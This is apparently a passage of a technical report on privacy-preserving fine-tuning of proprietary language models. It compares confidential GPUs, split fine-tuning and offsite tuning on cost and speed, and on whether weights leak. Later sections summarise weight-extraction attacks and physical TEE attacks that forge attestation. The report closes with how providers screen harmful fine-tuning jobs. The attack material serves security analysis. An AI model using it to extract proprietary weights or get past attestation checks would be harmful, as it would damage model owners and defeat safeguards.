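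The server runs the model in confidential VMs and must stay connected to Google for attestation. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the VMs shut down until it returns. This lets Google keep some control over a model running on someone else's premises, but a hospital that relied on the model would need a very reliable internet connection.

This version seems to allow use of the model but not fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* lists two functions, one for chat requests and one for listing the available models. The only supported model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the release notes describe the product as a public preview that began in September 2025. Google Cloud already offers fine-tuning for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in its ordinary cloud.

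NVIDIA describes the product a little differently. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted when Gemini runs on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. Buck may be describing another version of the product or a planned feature. A hospital should ask for a working tuning function before it buys a server.

Other companies are building tools that any provider could use. Fortanix (2026) announced a system for sending proprietary models to customers' own data centres, also for ordinary use. OPAQUE, another security company, has published an open standard, Weight Custody Manifest, for specifying which software may unlock a model and on what hardware. The permission must be renewed regularly, and if it lapses, the software must stop and erase its key.

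The standard is still at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the key exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but that the public demonstration uses made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. The test suite also checks models derived from an original, which could be useful for fine-tuned versions.

### What each side still has to trust

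Both parties have to trust the chip makers, usually Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can forge reports with valid signatures. The chips also need current security updates. In the *Bilateral Protection* experiments, the cloud platform reported itself as out of date, and the researchers had to set their rules to accept it. A hospital or provider would have to decide in advance whether to accept an out-of-date platform or stop the job.

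They also have to trust the software, including the operating system in the confidential VM and every library the training program uses. A reproducible build proves that the program matches its source code, but reviewers can still miss a flaw in that code. Several of these systems also don't try to protect against side channels, such as timing or memory use, which can reveal what a program is doing.

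The key service is another weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the provider's administrator account with a cloud company, changes the rules for releasing the key and decrypts the weights without attacking the TEE. The provider can avoid this by running its own key service, but then it has to build and secure it.

Finally, someone always has physical access to the machine. In a data centre, both sides have to trust the cloud company's staff not to tamper with the hardware. A user who keeps the server on their own premises may have it for years and could try physical attacks on the chips, some of which are known to work on real hardware. So a provider might allow its encrypted weights in a large cloud company's data centre but not in a hospital, even though the hospital would rather keep the machine and the letters in its own building.

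## What do these designs cost in time, memory and money?

For a job the size of the hospital's, the computing costs less than $100 under any of these designs. Confidential GPUs add roughly 10% to training time on current hardware. Split fine-tuning can take several times as long as ordinary fine-tuning because both sides wait for the network. Offsite tuning is quicker for the user than training the full model, but the provider first has to build the emulator.

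### Confidential GPUs

Some studies of confidential GPUs report added time, while others report lost throughput, the drop in work done per second. The same slowdown gives a different percentage on each measure, so a step that takes twice as long has 100% added time but 50% lost throughput.

The most detailed figures for current hardware come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran the same jobs on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits from low numbers. Their headline figure for training on eight GPUs, 10 to 13%, is added time:

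| Model | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Added time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 12% |
| 43 billion weights, mixture-of-experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 10% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 19% |

The headline leaves out the 8-bit run. A user would have little reason to choose 8-bit training on this system, because it was slower than 16-bit training even in ordinary mode.

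Asad and Grunseid report a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% when using a finished model with well-configured software. The loss was 34 to 39% for a model with 8 billion weights on a single GPU with the standard version of SGLang, a program for running language models.

### Why confidential mode is slower

Part of the overhead is a fixed delay for every command that the main processor sends to the GPU. A command takes about 3.5 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. When Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 9 billion weights, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The extra time, roughly 12 microseconds per command, added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5.

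Software can avoid most of this by recording the commands once and sending them as a bundle. In a synthetic test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Processing more texts in each batch also helps, because the fixed overhead becomes a smaller part of a longer step.

The 34 to 39% loss has a related cause. Ordinary software copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread. This and a few other patches cut the loss on one GPU to below 1%. The patches were not yet standard in mid-2026, so a buyer who installs the usual software may well see the 34 to 39% loss.

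The rest of the overhead comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs. A large model occupies several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Encryption slowed one common type of exchange from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16% (Asad and Grunseid's table gives 10%). Better software can reduce the amount of traffic but can't remove the slowdown from encrypting it, and this slowdown accounts for all of the overhead in the training runs.

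When people use the finished model, traffic is heaviest while the GPUs process the input. With inputs of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. The hospital's tool would process long letters and produce short summaries, so its loss might be closer to 14% than to the headline 1 to 3%.

### Other measurements, often higher

Most other studies ran finished models on NVIDIA's older H100 and H200 GPUs and did not measure training. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models at a fixed rate of requests. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight model on an H200 with short texts. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested repeatedly swapping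 several models in and out of one H100.

| Study | GPU | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | B200 | about 1–3% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% and 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | probably 26–39% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 34–39% |

The figures in three of these rows are converted from the published ones. Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that ordinary mode was 45 to 70% faster. Schambach and colleagues report an overhead of 35 to 63%, which is probably added time because the delay between tokens rose by similar percentages.

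The type of work probably matters more than commercial interest, which doesn't explain the whole spread because some of Schambach's co-authors also work for a confidential-computing company. Small models and short texts leave the GPU little to do between commands. By contrast, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) gives an overhead close to zero for a model with 70 billion weights on an H100, and NVIDIA reports minimal overhead in its own tests of the newer B300.

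Swapping models is slow because the weights have to cross the encrypted link between processor and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second on this link, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. A provider that kept a complete adapted model for every customer would face this delay at each swap. With LoRA, it could leave the base model in place and load only a small file.

The published figures are far worse for training on several older GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training steps on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. In this setup, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples, and the GPUs then combine their gradients. For GPT-2 XL, combining the gradients took 142 exchanges per step. Each exchange among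 four GPUs involves 12 rounds of encryption or decryption, so a single step needed 1,704 rounds.

Combining the gradients into fewer, larger packets reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL from 41.6 times to about 3 times. When two GPUs divided the weights between them instead of each holding a copy, confidential mode added only 21%.

Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption between GPUs in their own software because NVIDIA had not released drivers for it. On a single GPU, their emulation closely matched a real confidential H100, but nobody could check it on several GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found only one earlier paper that covered several GPUs of that generation, and it relied on emulation. In the GPT-2 XL test, each GPU processed only one example at a time, which left little computation to spread the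 overhead over.

The 41.6-fold slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how much a LoRA job would slow down on current hardware. If each GPU holds a copy of the model, LoRA also reduces the amount of data the GPUs exchange, because they need to combine gradients only for the small added matrices.

Confidential mode is harder to use for a model that needs several servers, because it slows data transfer between them. Chrapek and colleagues put the transfer limit at 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a B200 and the network, but they didn't measure the effect.

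The remaining overheads are small. Confidential mode reserves 0.7 gigabytes of memory on each B200, which has about 183 gigabytes available, and doesn't raise power use. Attestation took 1.2 seconds, excluding network delays, in the tests by Schambach and colleagues.

### Traffic in split fine-tuning

In split fine-tuning, the amount of traffic depends on the size of the activations. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model that represents each token by 8,192 numbers, as Llama models with 70 billion weights do. It processes 8 letters at a time, each 2,048 tokens long including its summary, and stores each number in 2 bytes. One transfer of activations then contains

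8,192 × 2,048 × 8 × 2 bytes ≈ 268 megabytes

The three-part split requires four such transfers per training step, two of activations and two of gradients. They total 1.07 gigabytes, which takes 8.6 seconds to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

For three passes over 2,000 letters, the hospital needs 750 steps. The transfers total about 805 gigabytes and take about 107 minutes. The letters take up about 16 megabytes as plain text, so split fine-tuning sends roughly 50,000 times as much data as uploading them once.

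| Connection | Transfer time per step | Transfer time for the job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.9 s | 11 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 8.6 s | 1.8 hours |
| Average 5G (31 megabits up, 167 down) | 166 s | 35 hours |

The 5G speeds come from *SplitCom* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a way to skip many of the transfers. LoRA changes the user's layers only slightly from one pass to the next, so the activations for a given letter also change slowly. The user keeps a copy of the activations it last sent for each letter and compares the new ones with them. If they are similar enough, the user sends nothing and the provider reuses the old ones.

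In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, this reduced uploads by up to 98.8%. In the three-part split, where it also applies to gradients, total traffic fell by up to 95.8%. Quality hardly changed, whereas simply storing the activations of GPT-2 XL in 4 bits made training collapse.

Savings this large depend on many passes over the same data, because the first pass has nothing to reuse. Reuse alone can save at most 90% over the ten passes Li and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, and at most two thirds over the hospital's three. The first pass would still take 36 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

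The same group later tried sending a compressed version of the change since the previous pass. *SplitLite* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 93.5% less upload traffic and 88.6% less total traffic, with no loss of quality on a set of language-understanding tests. The provider could also shrink the first pass with StreamSL, described in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, which leaves out the empty positions that pad short texts to the length of the longest one. If the hospital's letters averaged 1,000 tokens, this would halve the traffic without losing any information.

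Reusing activations may not work well with PrivPair, because each retraining of its obfuscation network would change the activations for every letter, so fewer would be similar enough to reuse.

The user's hardware can be modest. With two layers at each end of an 80-layer, 70-billion-weight model, the hospital would hold about 7 gigabytes of weights plus the tables that convert between tokens and activations. The provider has to keep the rest of the model in GPU memory, even while waiting for the network. The survey describes one remedy, Menos, in which several users share one frozen copy of the base model and the server moves idle adapters out of GPU memory.

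For homomorphic encryption, Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 10,000 times.

### Savings and costs in offsite tuning

Xiao and colleagues claim that offsite tuning makes training 6.5 times faster and reduces memory use 5.6-fold. Both figures come from GPT-2 XL and compare offsite tuning *with* LoRA to full fine-tuning *without* it. Much of the saving therefore comes from LoRA. These are their measurements on a single A6000 GPU:

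| Method | GPT-2 XL, tokens per second | GPT-2 XL, memory | OPT-1.3B, tokens per second | OPT-1.3B, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 957 | 39.9 GB | 1,316 | 30.5 GB |
| LoRA on the full model | 1,992 | 17.1 GB | 3,379 | 12.5 GB |
| Offsite tuning | 4,905 | 9.0 GB | 5,207 | 9.3 GB |
| Offsite tuning with LoRA | 6,257 | 7.2 GB | 8,525 | 6.2 GB |

Offsite tuning with LoRA is 3.1 times faster than LoRA on the full model for GPT-2 XL and uses 2.4 times less memory. For OPT-1.3B, it is 2.5 times faster and uses half the memory.

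The memory savings closely match the reduction in layers. The user trains with 20 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, a 2.4-fold reduction, and with 12 of OPT-1.3B's 24, a twofold reduction. An emulator that keeps more of the model should save less memory, so GradOT's larger emulators would probably reduce memory use by less than half.

For large models, even a heavily compressed emulator is big. If the provider keeps a third of the middle layers of a 70-billion-weight model, the emulator and adapter together take up about 52 gigabytes. They would fit in the 72 gigabytes of graphics memory on the Lausanne hospital's server, but leave limited room for training. Keeping 70% of the middle layers would require about 100 gigabytes, which would not fit. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a third of GPT-3 would still be huge.

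Network speed matters much less than in split fine-tuning, because the hospital downloads the 52 gigabytes only once, in about 7 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, and returns a small LoRA file.

The provider's main extra cost is distilling the emulator. Xiao and colleagues distilled theirs on one thirtieth of the Pile, a large public text collection. They didn't have the resources to do this for models with about 7 billion weights or more, but they expected that a model's owner could do it for a small fraction of the cost of pre-training.

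A rough calculation supports them. A thirtieth of the Pile is around 10 billion tokens. For a 70-billion-weight model, running the original layers and training the emulator on those tokens would take about 1,200 hours on one B200, at the speed that Asad and Grunseid measured in ordinary mode. The provider does this once per base model and can spread the cost of the GPU time over all its users, but it has to repeat the work if it wants emulators for particular tasks or often releases new base models. GradOT needs no distillation, so it avoids most of this computation.

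### The price of one job

GPU rental prices vary by cloud company and contract length, so this example assumes a round $5 per GPU-hour. The hospital fine-tunes a 70-billion-weight model on its 2,000 letters, again with three passes, or 12.3 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. At the speeds from Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit runs, which were presumably per GPU, the job needs 2.3 GPU-hours in ordinary mode (about $11) and 2.6 in confidential mode (about $13). A small job would probably use the GPUs less efficiently and needs time for loading and testing, so the real bill could be several times higher.

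Split fine-tuning costs the same $11 if the provider can give its GPUs other work during the transfers. If eight GPUs sit idle for those 107 minutes, the job costs about $83. Offsite tuning with the smaller emulator takes about 0.9 GPU-hours, or $4. Building that emulator costs the provider about $6,000.

Chrapek and colleagues put the price of one H100 card at about $30,000. If the hospital bought eight, it would spend about $240,000 before paying for the rest of the server. Buying a confidential server for its own premises therefore makes sense only if the hospital uses it for much more than one fine-tuning job.

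For a small finished model, the hospital might not need a confidential GPU. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B in small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TEE on an Intel processor. The Intel processor's cost advantage disappeared with large batches or longer inputs, so it may not apply to discharge letters, which are fairly long.

| Design | Computing for the example job | What the user pays for | What the provider pays for |
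|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | $11 | The provider's fee | GPUs for training and use |
| Offsite tuning | $4, plus a share of the emulator's $6,000 | GPUs that can hold the emulator | Building the emulator; GPUs for the plug-in model |
| Split fine-tuning | $11 to $83 | A small GPU and a fast connection | GPUs, including any idle time; its own connection |
| TEE in a cloud | $13 | Rented confidential GPUs; review of the training program | A key service; review of the training program |
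| TEE on the user's premises | Mostly the purchase of the server | The server, with $240,000 for eight H100 cards alone | A key service; support for the installation |

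## Can a user recover the hidden weights?

Nobody appears to have rebuilt a complete large language model through offsite tuning or split fine-tuning. But few researchers have tried, and some emulators contain more than half of the original layers. A TEE should disclose no weights, but someone who can tamper with the machine may be able to extract them all.

### What a provider can lose

The worst outcome is for a user to recover the exact weights. A less serious one is a working copy, which has different weights but gives similar answers. The user might also learn only structural facts, such as the number of layers or the width (how many numbers represent each token). These aren't enough to run the model, but a competitor could learn something about its design from them. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) divides model theft in the same way.

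Researchers judge a working copy by what *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) calls accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it agrees with the original, even when the original is wrong. If a model and its copy each misclassify a different 10 of 100 letters, both have 90% accuracy, but the copy's fidelity is 80%.

A working copy of the model can be nearly as damaging as the exact weights. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), someone who has the copy can study it offline or fine-tune it for harmful purposes, outside the provider's access controls.

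Every design, including hosted fine-tuning, allows some copying. The hospital could collect summaries from the finished model and train an open model to imitate them. The designs differ in how much they reveal beyond the model's outputs.

### How much of the model an emulator contains

OPT-6.7B has 32 layers. Xiao and colleagues kept 18 of the 28 middle layers for the emulator and used the four outer layers as the adapter. The user receives these 22 layers with their original weights, or about 70% of the model. Layer-drop removes evenly spaced layers, so the user has the original layers on both sides of each of the ten missing ones.

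| Model and emulator | Layers the user receives | State of the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, layer-drop (Xiao and colleagues) | 22 of 32 | Original weights |
| OPT-6.7B, layer-drop (Shi and colleagues) | 20 of 32 | Original weights |
| BLOOM-7.1B, layer-drop | 16 of 30 | Original weights |
| OPT-1.3B, distilled | 12 of 24 | Originals, then trained further |
| GPT-2 XL, distilled | 20 of 48 | Originals, then trained further |
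| OPT-1.3B, GradOT | Parts of all 24 | About 60% of the weights |

Distillation changes the weights in the emulator's middle layers, so the user no longer has exact copies of the original layers. The four adapter layers are still exact copies. The distilled layers began as exact copies too, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how much training changed them. Distillation also improves the emulator's performance, so the provider discloses fewer exact weights but gives away a better working copy of the model.

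Reducing a matrix's rank permanently removes information. Suppose an attention matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and the provider keeps only the 1,024 largest rank-one pieces. To recover the original matrix, the user would still need (4,096 − 1,024)², or about 9.4 million, numbers that the emulator leaves undetermined. But ScaleOT compresses only the attention matrices, so the feed-forward blocks of the layers it keeps seem to reach the user intact. In OPT models, those blocks hold about two thirds of a layer's weights.

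GradOT also removes channels from the feed-forward blocks and leaves the weights of the remaining channels unchanged. The user receives part of every middle layer but none in full, and can tell how many layers the model has. With layer-drop, the provider could keep that number secret.

Quantization would be the worst choice for secrecy, because the user would receive every weight in slightly rounded form.

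### Why a low score does not protect the weights

The score gap between the emulator and the plug-in model is a poor measure of how well the weights are hidden, though Yao and colleagues, among others, treat it as "privacy". Before any tuning, Xiao and colleagues' emulator for OPT-6.7B averaged 28.5% on the eight question-answering tests, compared with 48.4% for the full model. It answered none of the WebQuestions items correctly. By this measure the model is well protected, yet the emulator and adapter together contain 70% of its weights.

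The deleted weights can't be calculated from the emulator alone. But the user can also query the plug-in model, whose answers depend on the missing layers. Researchers don't yet know whether someone could rebuild the model by combining the emulator with those answers. Xiao and colleagues left this question to future research in 2023. In 2025, Shi and colleagues used the number of shared layers as a rough measure of exposure and warned that the emulator might add to the risk, but they also left measuring that risk to later work. No one appears to have published an attempt to rebuild a model from a layer-drop emulator.

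The closest test is in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studied models that run on a customer's own machines with some layers hidden in secure hardware. The attacker knew the design of the hidden layers, had the weights of all the others, and could see the hidden part's output and the full model's answers. The attack used about 51,000 examples.

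When the secure hardware hid only the last layer of Llama 2 70B, the attacker obtained a good working copy:

| Ability | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | 74% | 73% |
| Reading comprehension | 65% | 60% |
| World knowledge | 53% | 40% |
| Code | 25% | 19% |
| Mathematics | 53% | 42% |
| General ability | 62% | 59% |

Hiding early layers worked much better. Huang and colleagues found that hiding only the first two of the 80 layers protected against copying about as well as hiding the whole model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, copies of models with hidden early layers scored almost zero. Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for hiding early layers, but it applies to an idealized, infinitely deep network, so the experiments are better evidence.

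Offsite tuning falls somewhere between these cases. In the OPT-6.7B example, the first missing layer is fairly early, at the fifth, but the user has the first four. The user also has an emulator that works to some extent, whereas Huang and colleagues' attacker started with random values for the hidden layers. Their results therefore don't settle whether a user could recover the hidden weights.

They do suggest that a provider should withhold the earliest layers. Unfortunately, these are among the layers that offsite tuning puts in the adapter.

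### Why gradients reveal more than answers

In split fine-tuning, the user never receives the provider's layers but gets numbers calculated from them at every step.

A model with a single layer and weights 2, −1 and 3 gives the answer 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 for the input (1, 1, 1). Many other sets of weights would give the same answer. The gradient with respect to the input is how much the answer changes as each input number changes. For this model it is (2, −1, 3), so a user can read all the weights from one gradient.

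This stops working once there are more layers. If a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, the gradient is 6, and it would also be 6 if the weights were 1 and 6. Real networks also have non-linear steps between their layers. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on a simple two-layer network in which gradients revealed the size of certain weight combinations but not their signs.

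Li and colleagues therefore tried to make working copies of VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The original classified 91.9% of the test pictures correctly. The attacker was a participant who had the user's layers, knew the design of the provider's layers and received gradients, but could not see the model's predictions. All the experiments ran on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

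The table gives the copies' best accuracy when the provider's weights were already trained and changed little or not at all. The attacks with gradients used 100,000 gradient queries.

| Layers held by the provider | 1,000 training pictures, no gradients | Gradients, no training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 70.3% | 35.5% |

The copy that exceeded 90% accuracy with five hidden layers used the user's six real layers and a small part of the original training data (1,000 pictures), but no gradients. A copy trained on the same pictures without those six layers reached only 49.6%. Using gradients along with the training pictures made little difference, so gradients mainly helped an attacker who lacked suitable data.

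Gradients also became much less useful when the provider's layers were still changing. When training started from scratch with five hidden layers, the best attack that used gradients but no training pictures reached only 40.0%. This matters for language models because split fine-tuning usually keeps the provider's layers frozen, so the user gets consistent information throughout the job.

A provider can make copying harder by keeping more layers, but the user then has fewer layers, which hide the user's data less well. Li and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the weights in the user's layers small. The penalty made copying harder, but its mildest version lowered the original model's accuracy to 90.4%.

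### Does this carry over to language models?

A user probably can't recover the hidden weights directly. Even for image classifiers, copying became much harder when the provider held eight layers or the task was more complex. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the copy was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the original when the provider held five layers. In the hospital's example, the provider would hold 76 layers with tens of billions of weights, and a useful general copy would need to write text on almost any subject.

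On the other hand, the user receives a lot of data. In the hospital's example job, the provider sends about 400 gigabytes of activations and gradients, while a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Much of the traffic is repetitive, and having more numbers than unknown weights doesn't make the weights practical to calculate. But the provider can't assume that the exchange contains too little information to reveal the weights.

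Recovering exact weights is harder still. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain why existing methods for small networks don't work on commercial language models. These models are far larger, contain parts such as attention and normalization that the methods can't handle, and return answers with limited precision. The models also accept only whole tokens, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. Split fine-tuning removes this last obstacle, because the user sends activations, which can take almost any value.

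Most of the attacks in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* target the user's data or corrupt the training. Only two sets of experiments discussed here give some indication of how well a split design protects a language model's owner.

Huang and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which the attacker had the first six layers, while secure hardware hid the rest and added noise to the output. With the same 51,000 or so examples, the attacker's copy of Llama 2 70B scored close to zero on TriviaQA and did about as well as guessing on PIQA, where each question has two possible answers. This suggests that a large hidden section is hard to copy, but the attacker received no gradients, and an ordinary split has no added noise.

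The other is in *VeilTune*, where the provider's secret was a LoRA adapter of only about 131,000 numbers on RoBERTa-large, an open-weight model. In one split design, the user saw the activations for a single batch of 32 examples and made a copy that agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2% of test sentences in SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

The SST-2 result is less dramatic than it sounds because the task is easy. A model the user trained alone, on 16 examples of each answer, already agreed with the adapter on 90.6% of the sentences. On RTE, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, copying under the split design raised agreement from 72.4% to 93.0%. When the user saw only the model's scores for each possible answer, copying worked less well, but it still raised agreement on every test if the user added public sentences as extra queries.

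The base weights were public, so these results don't show that a user could recover a hidden base model. They do matter to a provider that wants to include its own secret adapter, such as one trained on medical text. VeilTune protects such an adapter by running the whole training step on encrypted shares of the numbers, so the user sees nothing that depends on the adapter. On RoBERTa-large, which is tiny by current standards, accuracy stayed within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training.

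Shi and colleagues' combination of offsite training and split use poses a particular problem for the provider because it gives the user both a set of original layers and outputs from the complete middle section. Together, these seem a better starting point for copying than either alone.

### Recovering weights through ordinary queries

Anyone who can query a model may learn something about its weights, even without taking part in training. Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2024 on commercial OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They needed ordinary paid access to an interface that returned token probabilities and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

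"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, up to an unknown linear transformation. This layer turns activations into token scores. The attack cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, and it also revealed their widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found the width for $200 and $800 but did not extract the layer, which they estimated would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

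The final layer is a small part of a large model. In Llama 65B, one of the open models that Carlini and colleagues used to check their method, it holds about 0.4% of the weights. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to further layers.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding token scores to protect the final layer also makes proxy tuning harder for users.

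Offsite tuning and three-part split fine-tuning already give the user the last layers, so the user would learn little from this attack. The user's layers also reveal the model's width. A TEE hides more, but the size of an encrypted file still roughly indicates the number of weights in the model, unless the provider pads the file. Carlini and colleagues also cite an attack that ran from another program on the same server and found the sizes of all hidden layers.

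### Physical attacks on TEEs

Some TEE designs keep disguised weights on ordinary GPUs. *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025) describes an attack on models stored on users' own devices. The attack could recover the private weights from the disguised ones outside the TEE, because the disguises preserved certain similarities in direction. It relies on comparing the weights with those of a related public model, so it may threaten a provider less if that provider has never released such a model.

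Keeping the whole model inside the TEE avoids that problem, but researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs in autumn 2025. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50. TEE.fail extended these attacks to DDR5 memory and to Intel's and AMD's newest protections, TDX and SEV-SNP. According to SC Media, it needed only cheap, widely available electronics.

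The attacker needs physical access to the server and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes. TEE.fail recovered cryptographic keys, including those that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that it also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential VM.

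None of these reports describes stolen model weights. But a forged attestation report could lead the provider's key service to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, which would expose the exact weights of the whole model at once. The forged report could even come from a different chip than the one meant to run the job. A key service should therefore check which machine is requesting the key, as well as whether the signature is genuine.

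Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models, the lists of dangers their products are meant to withstand. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and says its position has not changed. According to Wombatech, NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, and none of the three companies makes this exclusion prominent.

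Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that secure enclaves (TEEs) are supposed to protect against this kind of access. I think the exclusion is defensible for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers, but not for a provider that puts its weights on a machine the user owns.

Fixing the problem will be difficult. The memory encryption in these chips always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, which gives an attacker patterns to compare. According to an article quoted on Schneier on Security, early versions of SGX used a stronger method but protected at most 256 megabytes. Applying that method to the terabytes of memory in a modern server would seriously slow the server down.

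Researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the Battering RAM attack, SecurityWeek reports. Intel recommended protecting servers physically and pointed to an additional memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. No hardware fix from 2026 seems to be widely reported, but one may exist, so a provider should ask about the exact processor it plans to use.

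When the server is on the hospital's premises, the provider is trying to hide its weights from an organisation that has physical access to the machine, which a user of a cloud data centre doesn't have. Regular online checks, such as those for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, don't fully solve this, because someone with a stolen signing key could answer them with forged reports. The provider can add seals, cameras and inspections, and the contract can forbid opening the server. But the provider then relies partly on the hospital's honesty and physical security, which encrypting the weights was supposed to make unnecessary.

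## Can the provider refuse a harmful job it runs or hosts?

With hosted fine-tuning, the provider can refuse a harmful job at every stage, although its checks miss many harmful jobs. A TEE can run the same checks without showing anyone the data, but then nobody can look at the data to correct a mistake. Of the three designs, split fine-tuning is the weakest at refusing harmful jobs, because if it really hides the user's text, the provider has to rely mostly on knowing who the user is.

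### Five points at which a provider can say no

A provider can refuse a job because of who the customer is, what the training data contain, or how the finished model behaves in tests. It can also adjust the training so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests, and it can monitor what people ask the model after deployment.

For split fine-tuning, the table assumes that the user keeps the first and last layers and hides its text well.

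| Point of refusal | Hosted | Split | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the data contain | Yes, the provider can read them | No | Yes, through an agreed filter |
| How training proceeds | Yes | Only in the provider's own layers | Yes, if the agreed program includes it |
| How the finished model behaves | Yes | No, unless the user hands over its layers | Yes, before anything leaves the TEE |
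| What people ask after deployment | Yes | Barely, but the provider can stop running its layers | Yes, if the model runs in a TEE with a filter |

### What hosted services check

Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. This is a step in closing the service, but its effect is similar to that of a safety check because the remaining customers are all ones OpenAI has dealt with before.

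Other providers rely partly on contracts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using its models to help build weapons of mass destruction, write malicious code or remove safeguards. The policy covers people who download the weights as well as Tinker users. A contract gives the company grounds to cut off a customer but doesn't help it notice a violation.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks on OpenAI models that customers tune in Microsoft's cloud. Before training, a filter scans the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if any exceeds a set severity. After training, the service simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft promises to keep only the verdict and not to store training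 data for these checks.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests finished models. OpenAI blocks any model that fails too many examples in one category. It also monitors requests to GPT-5 and later models and sorts them by risk, according to its *Safety checks*. An organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, then loses access if it continues, usually after seven days. The only models that customers can still fine-tune are versions of GPT-4.1, so it's unclear whether this monitoring covers them.

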